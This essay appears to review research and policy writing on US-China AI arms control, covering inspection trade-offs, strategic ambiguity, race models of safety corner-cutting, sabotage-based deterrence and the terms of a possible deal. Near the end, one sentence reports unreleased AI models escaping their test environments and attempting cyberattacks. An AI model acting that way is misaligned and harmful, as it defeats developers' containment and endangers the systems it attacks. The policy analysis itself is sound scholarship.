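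*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to a specific agreement. The United States and China would declare and monitor any training run above a set size, but could keep developing AI. Each would get a warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to last. If a large lead could become permanent, the trailing state would welcome the warning, but the leader would have no incentive to take part.

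Daley also doubts that the amount an inspection leaks is fixed. Inspectors checking the size of a run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The Prover also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from stored data. Better analysis would let the Verifier detect more without inspections, which makes a deal easier, but it would also let the Verifier learn more from each inspection. Daley thinks the second effect could be large enough to shrink the range of deals both sides would accept. That is plausible, but nobody has measured either effect for a real monitoring system.

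### The dead zone and the trust dilemma

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about AI than the general theory requires. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI's military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors need more access, and AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so that access reveals more secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspectors checking AI models would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

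This is a strong argument against opening models to a rival, but a weaker one against counting chips, which requires none of that material. It also has little to do with the gap between rivals, because Vaynman and Volpe assume that other governments and companies will see major breakthroughs fairly easily and that the leading powers will reach them at about the same time. If so, inspections would reveal little new about who is ahead, and the danger would come from what they reveal about code and military systems.

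In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed, but think that controls on superintelligence could. No economy depends on superintelligence before someone builds it, and a project to build it should look different from most civilian work. The project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see without inspections. States could also keep the chips that train such models separate from those that run military systems.

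The separation is less clear in practice. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work, and that satellite images can't show which of these is running. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller.

Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that a race to build superintelligence would be disastrous even for the leader. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumption behind calls for an American crash programme, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals might attack before the project was finished, the developers might lose control of the system, and whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home. If so, both states would prefer mutual restraint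 to winning. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side is willing to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing so, and even quite poor verification might provide that much confidence. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9, the state would need to be at least 50% confident, and if it were above 10, no amount of verification would make holding back the better choice.

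Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, makes verification harder as the stakes rise, as the last two rows of the table above show. The two results are compatible because the stakes differ. In Katzke and Futerman's model, higher stakes mean that a race does more damage to everyone, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's they mean that successful arming is worth more, which increases the reward for cheating. Which result applies depends on what governments believe. A government that expects to control superintelligence and keep its lead will think cheating is worthwhile. President Trump's reported reluctance to add guardrails suggests that the US government is closer to this view than to the trust dilemma.

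### Sceptics of AI arms control

Some critics reject the comparison with arms control. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military competition in AI doesn't meet the traditional definition of an arms race, although it still carries risks. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reported the sceptics' view that AI is exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology from the civilian economy. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) goes further, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see.

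This is a good objection to limits on how states use AI. It doesn't rule out limits on training, which needs large numbers of chips. It also doesn't refute Coe and Vaynman's theory, which doesn't depend on AI being a weapon. The theory applies whenever a state could gain by secretly breaking a limit and inspections would reveal something valuable besides whether the state is complying.

Dodge and Hochberg's stronger argument is that American courts and companies would hold the United States to a treaty, while the Chinese government could let its own developers ignore it. They also think Beijing favours controls because it is behind and slowing everyone down would help it catch up. If they are right, the United States would need a much higher chance of detecting violations than China would. In a version of Coe and Vaynman's model where both states can arm and inspect, included in their appendix,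 a severe trade-off for either state rules out a deal.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this is one of the costly actions a state takes when it has no agreement. Denial could still be the better choice for a leader that can preserve a large advantage with little effort, but Dodge and Hochberg's examples of smuggled servers and Chinese buyers renting restricted chips through the cloud suggest that it is difficult and incomplete. Dodge and Hochberg also want the controls to cover chips already sold abroad. To enforce that, the United States would have to find out where those chips are, which is much of what a treaty register would record.

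### Ways to soften the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman suggest three conditions that would make agreements easier. One is a third party that inspects everything and reports only whether each state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, since the rival never sees the evidence. The arrangement fails if a state doubts the inspectors' impartiality or suspects that its rival has spies among them, as the United States reportedly had among the inspectors in Iraq.

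An independent agency could count a country's AI chips and report only that the total was below the limit. But a government with much at stake may not trust the agency's report, which is why the MIRI draft lets the United States and China see all the evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems could eventually review code for compliance without leaking it, but both governments would then have to trust the reviewing system.

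Better sensors also help, because a state that can check a limit from outside doesn't need to send inspectors. Spy satellites made some Cold War agreements possible this way. Sensors good enough to count a rival's AI chips could do the same, but they would also reveal much of the gap between the two states, so they wouldn't protect a state that wanted to keep its standing secret.

The third condition is openness. Two open societies should find it easier to reach an agreement, since each can learn a lot about the other from public sources. The United States is more open than China, as it was more open than the Soviet Union. During the Cold War, Washington pressed for inspections because it felt its own openness put it at a disadvantage, and Moscow resisted them.

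States can also limit what inspectors accidentally see. In the 1980s, American negotiators did this at a Soviet missile factory with a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. This would make inspections of civilian sites safer, but inspectors would still learn how many chips were there.

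In a note on the interwar talks, Coe and Vaynman describe a more drastic solution, a ban on manufacturing any motor vehicles. Governments struggled to limit mechanised armies because civilian vehicles could be put to military use. Spies could have checked a total ban without inspections, but the economy would have lost the benefits of cars and lorries. Similarly, a ban on all large AI training runs would be easier to check than a ban on military ones, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. But it would also sacrifice the civilian benefits of those models.

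## The view that states should keep their standing uncertain

Coe and Vaynman treat what inspectors learn as an unwanted side effect of checking. Some officials and theorists go further and think rivals are safer when neither is sure how strong the other is. If so, a check that revealed how strong each side is could do harm even if both governments kept the agreement.

Governments have three main reasons to be deliberately ambiguous about how advanced their AI is. A weak state can deter attack and bargain harder if its rival doesn't know how weak it is. A state that is ahead is less likely to provoke sabotage, a preventive war or a crash programme if nobody is sure that it leads. And when two states are nearly level, both may be more careful if neither knows, because knowing that the race is close tempts each to spend less time on safety.

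### Hiding weakness: China's case against counting warheads

Chinese officials and scholars have developed the weaker state's argument most fully, in defending the secrecy of China's nuclear arsenal. In *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the ministry's arms control chief distinguished transparency "in doctrines" from transparency "in numbers". Fu called China the most open nuclear power about doctrine, because it promises unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first. But he said China had so few warheads that it needed a "certain degree of ambiguity" about the number for its deterrent to work. American estimates then put its arsenal in the low 200s, against about 6,000 warheads for the United States.

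Wu Riqiang explains the reasoning in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). Most Chinese scholars think openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. They point out that Washington worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones. They also think disclosing numbers favours strong states, which can use their figures to pressure others, while a weak state's figures show where it is vulnerable. One of them, Teng Jianqun, writes that strong and weak countries can't be held to "the same standard of transparency". Beijing Review (2012) made the same case to foreign readers.

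Wu argues that the United States and Russia can tell each other how many weapons they have and where they are because their arsenals are so large. Britain and France can publish their missile numbers because each always has a quiet submarine at sea. When Wu was writing, China had a small arsenal, usually kept its land-based missiles off alert and could not build quiet submarines, so its deterrent depended on an attacker being unsure it could destroy every weapon. If an attacker could find and destroy 200 warheads, the difference between China having 200 and 230 would matter a great deal.

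Wu supports some disclosure, recommending that China publish an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads. The exact number of warheads and their locations would help an attacker, but the rough size of the arsenal would not. An upper limit would leave the exact gap uncertain, as would the answer "below 10^27 FLOP" in an AI agreement.

Western analysts usually reply that a state can change its intentions much faster than its forces, and can lie about them. The Obama administration wrote in its review of nuclear policy, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Great Nuclear Wall*, that China's lack of transparency "raises questions about China's future strategic intentions". Fu's interviewer, Elena Chernenko, suggested that ambiguity also lets others exaggerate. An American official, Marshall Billingslea, had spoken of 1,000 Chinese warheads, several times the Pentagon's estimate. Wu answers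 such claims by saying that outsiders can work out the maximum number of warheads from the amount of nuclear material China has produced. This is a good answer, but it means that Chinese ambiguity has been tolerable partly because other evidence limits it.

The argument has since weakened. The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions are Worrying the World* reports that Beijing has expanded its stockpile rapidly while resisting commitments to transparency. Fu had said in 2020 that China saw no need to enlarge its forces very much, so an American planner who relied on stated intentions would probably have underestimated the build-up. China's position has hardly changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* reports that the white paper, China's first on the subject in 20 years, still says that transparency must be voluntary and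 that intentions and policies matter most. Some Chinese scholars do want more openness, including Yang Chengjun, who thinks excessive secrecy shows a lack of confidence.

Much of this applies poorly to AI. A promise about how a state will use its models doesn't help anyone check a cap on training. A state that is behind in AI may have nuclear weapons that deter an invasion, however few chips it has. By opening up, it mainly risks losing bargaining power, since a rival that knows it has far more chips may demand better terms or prefer to race.

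### Why armed and unarmed states both refuse inspectors

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains how a state can hide weakness by staying silent, even though a strong state would want to show its strength to deter attack. The obvious objection is that silence would therefore reveal weakness. Coe and Vaynman rely on similar reasoning when they assume that states have already revealed whatever it helps them to reveal.

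In the model, a big power has to decide whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who attacks even an armed rival; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the rival is likely enough to be unarmed. Before that, the small power decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm, which may fail. It is probably an ordinary state that wants weapons for defence, but it could be a reckless one that might pass them to terrorists. Inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. They can tell whether the small power has weapons, but not whether it is reckless.

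An unarmed small power refuses inspections because opportunists would attack if they knew it was unarmed. An armed one also refuses, because the big power would take a display of weapons as a sign of recklessness and might attack to get rid of them. It would draw that conclusion because a reckless state values its weapons more in peacetime, and so has more to gain by showing them if that would prevent an attack. Since both armed and unarmed states refuse, the big power learns nothing from a refusal.

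Silence also gives the small power less reason to arm. Weapons limit the damage from an attack, and if the big power can see them, they also deter opportunists. If it can't, opportunists behave the same way whether or not the weapons exist.

Suppose an attack costs the small power 10, weapons would reduce that loss by 9, and an attempt to get them costs 2 and succeeds half the time. Suppose also that the big power attacks a visibly unarmed rival 50% of the time and a visibly armed one 6% of the time. With full disclosure, an attempt to arm saves the small power this much on average:

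0.5 × [(0.50 × 10) − (0.06 × 1)] ≈ 2.5

The small power always tries, because this is more than the 2 it gives up by trying. With full ambiguity, the attempt saves 0.5 × 9 × p on average, where p is the chance of an attack, so it is worth making only if p is above 44%.

The table below completes the example with more invented values. The big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, and fighting an armed rival lowers its payoff by 6. Leaving a small power armed lowers the big power's payoff by 1 if the small power is ordinary and by 7 if it is reckless. One small power in ten is reckless.

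| Outcome | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an ordinary small power tries to arm | 100% | 27% |
| Chance that the small power ends up armed | 50% | 17% |
| Chance of an attack | 28% | 44% |
| Average loss to an ordinary small power | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Doves, hawks and opportunists all do better under ambiguity here, and the ordinary small power does slightly better. But attacks become more common, because the small power is now usually unarmed and the big power can infer this. Some opportunists also attack a small power that turns out to be armed, which Baliga and Sjöström call a mistake. If weapons reduced the loss by 8 instead of 9, and trying to acquire them lowered the small power's payoff by 1.8, these mistakes would leave it slightly worse off under ambiguity, although the big power would still prefer ambiguity.

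The benefit of secrecy depends on the cost of arming. If weapons are very cheap, the small power will get them whatever the big power can see, and secrecy only deprives opportunists of useful information. If weapons are very expensive, the small power won't arm even when everyone can see that it is defenceless, so the big power gains nothing from secrecy. Secrecy discourages arming enough to make every kind of big-power leader better off only when the cost is between these extremes.

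The big power's messages can also affect whether the small power arms. Opportunists ask for inspections because they would act on the results. Doves and hawks have already made up their minds, so both send friendly messages, hoping the small power won't arm. A small power that receives a demand for inspections therefore concludes that it faces an opportunist, and arms.

This is a useful warning that asking to see a rival's data centres may prompt the rival to build more. But the weapons in the model have no civilian use, unlike AI chips. A state that lags in AI would buy chips for its economy even if it felt perfectly safe, so ambiguity would discourage it much less than it discourages the small power in the model.

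### Hiding a lead from a rival that might attack

A country can invite attack by growing stronger as well as by being weak. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Such a country has reason to hide its strength in both cases.

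In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the fear of a strong rival in AI and propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert interference and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroy the data centres with missiles. According to the theory, each government would foresee this and not make the bid.

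A government that is ahead might conclude that it should hide its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is mainly about how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think this would be very hard if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, and easier if rivals doubted that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was on track to get it, or that it would be used against them. A rival that feels threatened may also develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

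Together, these doubts lower a rival's estimate of the danger. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States is on track to get it, and a 30% chance that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the three are independent, the rival would put the danger at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. If it would resort to sabotage only above 10%, it holds back. An inspection that proved the United States was on track would raise its estimate to 15%, above its threshold for sabotage.

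Secrecy can also provoke an attack. If the rival already thought there was an 80% chance that the United States was on track, the danger would be 12%, and the rival would attack even if the American project was far behind schedule. An inspection could have shown that the project was behind. Hiding the gap protects a state only if its rivals' suspicions are fairly mild to begin with.

Researchers disagree about how likely a preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons for doubt, including that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that destroying a rival's programme might not be feasible. But it considers states more likely to risk nuclear war if it were "evident" that a rival's AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion,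 in which AI rapidly produces better AI. This gives a leading state a strong motive to hide such evidence.

### Whether sabotage deters anyone in the dark

MAIM is hard to use as an argument for secrecy because a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two mistakes a poorly informed government could make. It might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new algorithm and do nothing until it was too late. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised American officials in January 2025, suggests the second mistake is quite possible.

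Arnold also thinks it would be rational for a state to spread false information understating its progress, since this would protect it from sabotage. But if both sides did this, neither could trust a low estimate of the other's progress. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* describes how hidden projects could lead a state to wrongly believe that its opponent was training its best model in a particular data centre. The danger would be greatest if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks, because missiles would then be the only remaining threat.

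In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from building superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that good deterrence keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable", whereas a secret race would cause panic. They want states to start with espionage and move on to verification. MAIM explains why a leader might want to hide, but its proponents want the leader to be seen. If the leader hid successfully, it would escape the threat meant to restrain it.

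Hendrycks and Khoja do defend a different kind of ambiguity, in which a government leaves its rivals unsure exactly which activities would provoke sabotage. Similarly, the United States has never said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to prompt a nuclear response. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* recommends that Washington keep a detailed internal policy on responding to attacks on American AI, and a public version that is "deliberately less specific". Neither policy requires a government to hide how advanced its AI is. *MIRI's Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are both unclear and "unmonitorable". Governments could clarify the red lines by talking, but they could monitor compliance only by seeing what their rivals are doing.

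Hiding a lead may be sensible for one government, since it gains if its rival is complacent. But the practice may be dangerous if every state adopts it, because each would then have to guess at its rivals' progress when deciding whether to attack.

### Hiding a close race so that nobody cuts corners

A third argument for ambiguity, which doesn't involve an attack, is that developers may take more risks when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model.

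Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

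Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it would win with at best an s − Δ chance of success. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the follower s(1 − e). The follower holds back if:

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

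The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses safety of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 90%.

The paper compares this public case with two others. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability, and in the no-information case, teams don't know even their own. Capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and a higher μ means that capability matters more than risk-taking.

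With no information, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, so it loses ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2e). With e = 1 and μ = 2, s = 1, so both teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

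In the private case with two teams, each team chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it needs them to win. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the average chance of disaster is one in three. In the public case, it is 5/12, or about 42%, which is the average over all possible leads Δ of a risk equal to 1 − Δ, or zero when the lead is greater than 1.

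| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities raises the danger, and that everyone is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. However, they note that when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

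An AI agreement can't bring back the no-information case. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this case was close to reality, because researchers had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers know a good deal about what they can do with their own chips and methods, so states are already in something like the private case. Inspections would move them to the public case, which raises the danger in the first row by about eight percentage points. Most of the increase, from zero to 33%, comes earlier, in the move from no information to private information.

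These averages also combine very different results for close and uneven races. With e = 1 and μ = 2, if two teams with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7 kept them private, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.9 and have a 10% chance of disaster. The chance would be 90% if both teams knew how close they were. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2, it would be 40% in private and zero in public, because the leader would see that it could be careful without falling behind.

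If states revealed wide gaps and hid narrow ones, each would know that a refusal to disclose meant the race was close, and would cut corners. To keep a close race secret, they would also have to refuse disclosure when the gap was wide. They would then lose the extra caution that a leader can take when it knows its margin is safe.

The model also leaves out agreements, so each team chooses its own safety level and nobody can enforce a minimum. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the dangerous outcome, but concede in a footnote that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach. If a treaty enforced a minimum safety level for both sides, learning that the race was close would do much less damage.

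The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In a close race, a follower that gives up slightly more safety than the leader goes from certain defeat to certain victory, so the leader has to take enough risk to make overtaking pointless. Real developers can't be so sure of the outcome. A small sacrifice of safety would be much less tempting if it only improved a follower's chances from 45% to 47%. A later model that drops the assumption qualifies the conclusion that knowing the gap is dangerous.

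## The view that a known gap makes competition safer

Advocates of openness think governments do more harm by guessing at each other's progress than by knowing it. A government that can't see into a rival's AI programme may assume the worst and rush to match progress the rival hasn't made, as American planners did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. If both sides knew the gap and it was wide, the leader could be careful without much risk of being overtaken, and the follower might decide that racing was pointless.

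Uncertainty can also make a negotiation fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader and a follower are dividing a prize worth 1, and that a race would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong follower would win the race 40% of the time and a weak one 20%, so racing is worth 0.3 to a strong follower and 0.1 to a weak one. The leader could offer 0.3, which either kind of follower would accept, and keep 0.7. Or it could offer 0.1, which would leave it with 0.9 if the follower is weak, but only 0.5 on average if the follower is strong and races. If the leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the follower is weak, the low offer is worth 0.74 on average, so it makes that offer and accepts a 40% risk of a race. If it knew the follower's strength, it would offer 0.3 to a strong follower and 0.1 to a weak one, and either would accept.

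Although openness would make a race less likely in this example, a weak follower might prefer secrecy. If the leader thought the follower was probably strong, it would offer 0.3, and a weak follower would lose 0.2 by revealing its weakness.

### A race that the leader can lose

The strongest evidence against openness in the previous section came from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model but makes the winner depend partly on luck.

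Capability c, safety s, enmity e and the payoffs are as before, with each state's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A state's performance is again k = c − s, but the chance that the first state wins is now:

1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)])

The number m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

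Suppose two states have equal capabilities, e is 1 and both choose full safety. Each has a 50% chance of winning and the same chance of winning without a disaster. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it gains a lead of 0.1 in performance. At m = 1, this raises its chance of winning to only 52% and lowers its chance of winning without a disaster to 47%, so it does worse by cutting safety. At m = 6, the two chances are 65% and 58%, and at m = 20 they are 88% and 79%.

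The earlier calculation for teams with no information also gives the level of safety that two level states end up with, except that a tiny cut ε in one state's safety now raises its chance of winning by mε/4. The gain of mεse/4 equals the loss of ε/2 at:

s = 2/(me)

With e = 1, evenly matched rivals choose full safety if m is 2 or less, one-third of full safety at m = 6, and one-tenth at m = 20. In the version without luck, their safety falls to zero. Most of the difference between the two models' results therefore comes from the assumption that the best performer always wins. If that assumption is dropped, states that know they are evenly matched may still have little reason to reduce safety.

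### When disclosure helps and when it hurts

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases as the earlier model and find that the race is at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capability as when states know nothing. An agreement can't return states to knowing nothing, so the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge.

Disclosure leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. A simplified version of the model shows both effects. Suppose each state is equally likely to be weak, with a capability of 0, or strong, with a capability of 1, and that e is 1.

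| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.2 | Disaster risk if states know they are level | Disaster risk if states know they are 1 apart | Average risk, public | Average risk, private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 65% | 33% | 12% | 23% | 14% |
| 6 | 77% | 67% | 19% | 43% | 32% |

At m = 6, a strong state that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.81. It raises this to 0.95 if it learns that its rival is weak, and lowers it to 0.33 if it learns that its rival is also strong. The decrease is larger, so disclosure makes the race more dangerous on average. At m = 2, equally capable rivals have no reason to reduce safety, and disclosure makes the race very slightly safer.

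Emery-Xu and colleagues report the same pattern for a full range of capabilities, but with a higher turning point. In their simulation, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. They conclude that disclosure is dangerous only in highly decisive races, but a race can be quite decisive even when m is 6. The average gap between two capabilities there is 0.48, and a leader with that advantage would win about 95% of the time if both states were equally careful.

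The turning point is also doubtful, because the paper's formula for the private case doesn't fit the rest of the model. If the range of possible capabilities shrinks to a single value, states have nothing to learn, so all three cases should give the same level of safety. With e = 1, the paper's formula for states that know nothing gives 2/m, as does the calculation above for evenly matched rivals. The private formula gives about 1.4/m, so it makes states with private knowledge look more reckless than they should, which makes disclosure look better by comparison.

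In the table above, which works out each state's best choice directly instead of using that formula, the turning point is just above 2. This result isn't conclusive, because states in the example are exactly level half the time, which counts against disclosure. The paper's claim that disclosure makes moderately decisive races safer is less certain than its finding that knowing a race is close does little harm when luck matters a lot.

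Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A state that loses the race may still have run dangerous tests. This seems realistic for AI, since a developer in second place could also lose control of a model. When the loser contributes more of the risk, both states become less careful, because each bears less of the consequences of its choices. If winner and loser contribute equally and e is 1, safety can fall by half in the case where states know nothing.

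### How decisive is a small lead in AI?

Decisiveness tends to be low when a field is new and nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example of a race that moved from low to high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American scientists could forecast fairly well how long the remaining work would take, and the effect of extra effort was much more predictable.

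In 2023 they suggested that excitement about language models might be hype, citing experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. That reassurance is out of date. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), by May 2026 the newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

Today's AI development looks more like the later stage of the bomb project in that developers know more compute reliably produces better models. CNAS (2025) argued that the country with the most compute can train better models, use them more widely and run more of the experiments that lead to new methods. It expected these advantages to reinforce each other and widen the American lead over China. If that is right, even a modest lead in chips could matter a lot.

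Other evidence suggests that followers catch up quickly. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* pointed to GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relied entirely on Chinese chips and coded about as well as its rivals. It also quoted analysts who think language models have become commodities that differ mainly in price and ease of use. The Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to match American models' hacking abilities soon.

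However, fast followers show that the gap is small, not that the race has low decisiveness. A small gap in a highly decisive race is the most dangerous combination in the model. Fast followers are reassuring because coming second is less bad if the loser has an equally good AI system a few months later, which lowers e in the model. With m = 6, evenly matched rivals choose a safety level of one-third if e is 1, two-thirds if e is 0.5, and full safety if e is one-third.

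AI that speeds up AI research could remove that reassurance. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, treats this possibility as central to the debate over American technology controls. Suppose one state is three months ahead. If the capability of AI models doubles every year, the leader's models are about 19% better than the follower's. If it doubles every three months, they are twice as good. The same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability, and the follower might never be able to copy what the leader did.

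Until AI systems do most of the research, luck will still matter, because nobody knows which state will first find the methods that make rapid progress possible. The race is probably less decisive now than it would be after that point, so learning that it is close would tempt each side less to take risks. This is an argument for exchanging information early.

The model also assumes that governments agree on how decisive the race is, or at least know what the other thinks. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, a state that thinks a small lead matters little might still cut corners if it believes its rival disagrees. An inspector could tell each government how many chips the other has, but not how badly the other wants to win. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

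### Why the terms of a deal depend on the gap

These models of a race leave out the possibility that an agreement could change the rivals' incentives. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They compare it with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

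Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the follower is very far behind, the leader has little to fear and no reason to share anything.

A much simpler calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose winning is worth 10, racing lowers each state's payoff by 0.5, and a pact would give the follower knowledge worth 2 but lower the leader's payoff by 1. Let q be the follower's chance of winning a race. The follower signs if 2 is at least 10q − 0.5, its expected payoff from racing, so q must be at most 25%. The leader signs if the 1 it gives up is at most the 10q + 0.5 it would expect to lose by racing, so q must be at least 5%.

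If q is really 15%, both states should sign the pact. But a leader that thinks q is 2% won't share, and a follower that thinks it is 40% won't stop. In either case, evidence of the true gap could save the pact. But evidence could also end a pact if inspectors found that the follower's chance was 40%, because a follower that had been willing to sign when it thought it was further behind would now prefer to race.

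Stafford and Trager explain why the leader can't just pay the follower to stay out. If it paid in instalments, it would stop once it was so far ahead that the follower could no longer compete, and the follower would expect this. If it paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep that promise.

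The pact doesn't need perfect monitoring, and it would still reveal much about the gap. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. A follower that found year-old research better than its own would know it was at least a year behind. It is uncertain whether Washington would agree to share technology. Rhodium Group describes American policy as undecided between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute.

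A follower also cares about where an agreement would leave it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal keeps it in second place permanently. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for a slowdown, after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal that slows both countries.

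Whether a deal keeps China in second place depends on how its limits compare with what each country has already done. If both countries stopped training larger models today, China would stay behind. If both accepted a training compute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP when the United States had already reached it and China had reached 3 × 10^26, China could catch up in training compute in about ten months, assuming fourfold growth a year. The second deal is easier for China to accept and harder for the United States, and neither government can judge it properly without knowing roughly where the other stands.

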